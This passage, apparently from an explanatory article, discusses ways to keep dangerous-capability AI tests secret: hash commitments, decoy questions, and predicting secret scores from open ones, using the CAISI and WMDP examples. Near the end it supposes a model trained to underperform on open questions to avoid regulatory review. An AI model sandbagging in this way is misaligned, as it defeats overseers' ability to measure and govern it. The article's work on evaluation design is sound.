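Longer answers also make the test harsher, because the hash gives no credit for getting two out of three numbers right. A model that gets each number right 80% of the time will get all three right only about 51% of the time if its errors are independent. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so "130 degrees" and "130 °C" do not match, and the experts have to prescribe an exact format. Hash matching cannot mark a useful written plan.

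Nuclear secrets pose a more basic problem, because a published hash would let anyone confirm a correct guess, which the Energy Department's "no comment" policy is meant to prevent. An agency with less sensitive material might accept Bricman's argument that searching through possible answers can be made to take too much computing to be worthwhile, but officials worried about foreign governments with large computers are unlikely to.

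The questions are public as well, so they draw attention to the subjects that worry the experts. Bricman suggests hiding the important questions among many harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could get all of those right and still score only 10%. No one can tell whether a company has reported its score honestly, either. Bricman hoped that cryptographic proofs might eventually solve this, but in 2023 the tools were at an early stage.

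Hashing might be more useful to an agency for proving that it has not changed its test. Before testing any model, the NSA could put its tasks, marking rules and threshold into one file, add a long random string so that nobody could feasibly guess the contents and check the guess against the hash, and publish the file's hash. An auditor with clearance could later hash the file that officials had used for each company and check that the result matched the published hash. Outsiders would still learn nothing about the test's quality, but officials could not secretly change the threshold for a company they disliked.

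### Pairing an open test with a secret one

A government could also publish an open test whose scores predict the scores on its secret one. Cleared testers would run both tests on the same models and measure how closely the results agree. If they agreed closely, any developer could take the open test and estimate whether its model was likely to be covered. This would give De Mooy the public screen she wants, based on ability instead of the computing power used in training.

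Suppose testers have run the open and secret tests on five models. To see how well the open test predicts secret scores, they leave out one model at a time, fit a straight line to the other four and use it to predict the left-out model's secret score. This method, called leave-one-out testing, is fairer than checking the line against the models used to draw it.

| Model | Open score | Secret score | Secret score predicted from the other four | Error |
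|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 11% | 8.5% | 2.5 points |
| B | 40% | 13% | 15.9% | 2.9 points |
| C | 50% | 22% | 19.5% | 2.5 points |
| D | 60% | 23% | 25.9% | 2.9 points |
| E | 70% | 31% | 28.5% | 2.5 points |

The average error is under three points, and the models rank in the same order on both tests. Suppose the threshold for a covered model is a secret score of 50%, and a sixth model scores 80% on the open test. The line through the first five predicts a secret score of 35%, below the threshold, but the model scores 58%. Perhaps it has learned to combine steps that the open test covers separately. The six models rank in the same order on both tests, so a tester who looked only at the ranking would not notice that the prediction was wrong.

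The testers should therefore report the error in points, especially for models near the threshold, and say how far a new model lies beyond the earlier ones. They should also include models that differ in the dangerous subject but are otherwise similar. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so without this comparison even a test of French grammar might appear to predict hacking ability.

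*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary benchmarks, used small sets of questions from 19 cheaper tests to predict how models would do on four expensive tests of long tasks, such as repairing software. It checked the predictions on 14 models, leaving out one at a time. The average error was under four percentage points, and the predictions put pairs of models in the right order about 85% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which models to test fully, though about one pair in seven still came out in the wrong order. An agency that chose its open questions in this way would also have to check whether the choice revealed the subject of the secret ones.

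*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests a much lower standard. Before researchers use a safe task to draw conclusions about a dangerous one, the safe task should predict performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above, for example, 0.25. It would then explain more than a quarter of the variation in results that were not used to fit the prediction. The invented data in the table above give an R² of about 0.9. At exactly 0.25, the typical error is still about 87% as large as it would be if the tester ignored the safe task and predicted the average for everyone. An R² of 0.25 may be enough for choosing research tasks, but it is much too weak for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

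No government appears to have published a comparison between an open test and a classified one, but CAISI (2026) came close in May 2026 with its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evaluation gave four models' scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and PortBench, a private one in which models rewrite programs in another language. PortBench is not classified, but CAISI published only the scores and not the tasks.

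| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the public scores span 8 points and the private scores span 37. A line drawn through the three weaker models predicts that GPT-5.5 will score about 66% on PortBench, 12 points below its actual score. As in the invented example, the public test underestimates the strongest model, which testers most need to measure accurately. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two tests measure somewhat different skills.

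The same evaluation gives a reason to keep some tests private. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it performed more like one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included similar questions. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick those that made DeepSeek look bad.

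The closest published attempt on a dangerous subject is older. When Li and colleagues built the public WMDP benchmark, they set aside 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to release. They then tested two models on both sets of questions, before and after training that removed dangerous knowledge. Both times, each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This is better evidence than a simple ranking, because the training targeted the dangerous knowledge and left most of the models' general ability intact.

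Li and colleagues concluded that the public questions could reasonably stand in for the private ones. But both sets came from the same project and used multiple choice, so the private questions may have been more sensitive without requiring a different skill. With 122 questions, chance could move a score by up to nine points either way. The two models tested, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, were also far weaker than those of 2026, so scores on the two sets may no longer match.

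For this reason, any pairing of an open test with a secret one would need regular checks. Developers could also train their models on the open questions once they knew that officials used the scores, or train a model to do badly on them to avoid a review. Cleared testers would have to run both tests on each new leading model and announce when the open score no longer predicted the secret one.
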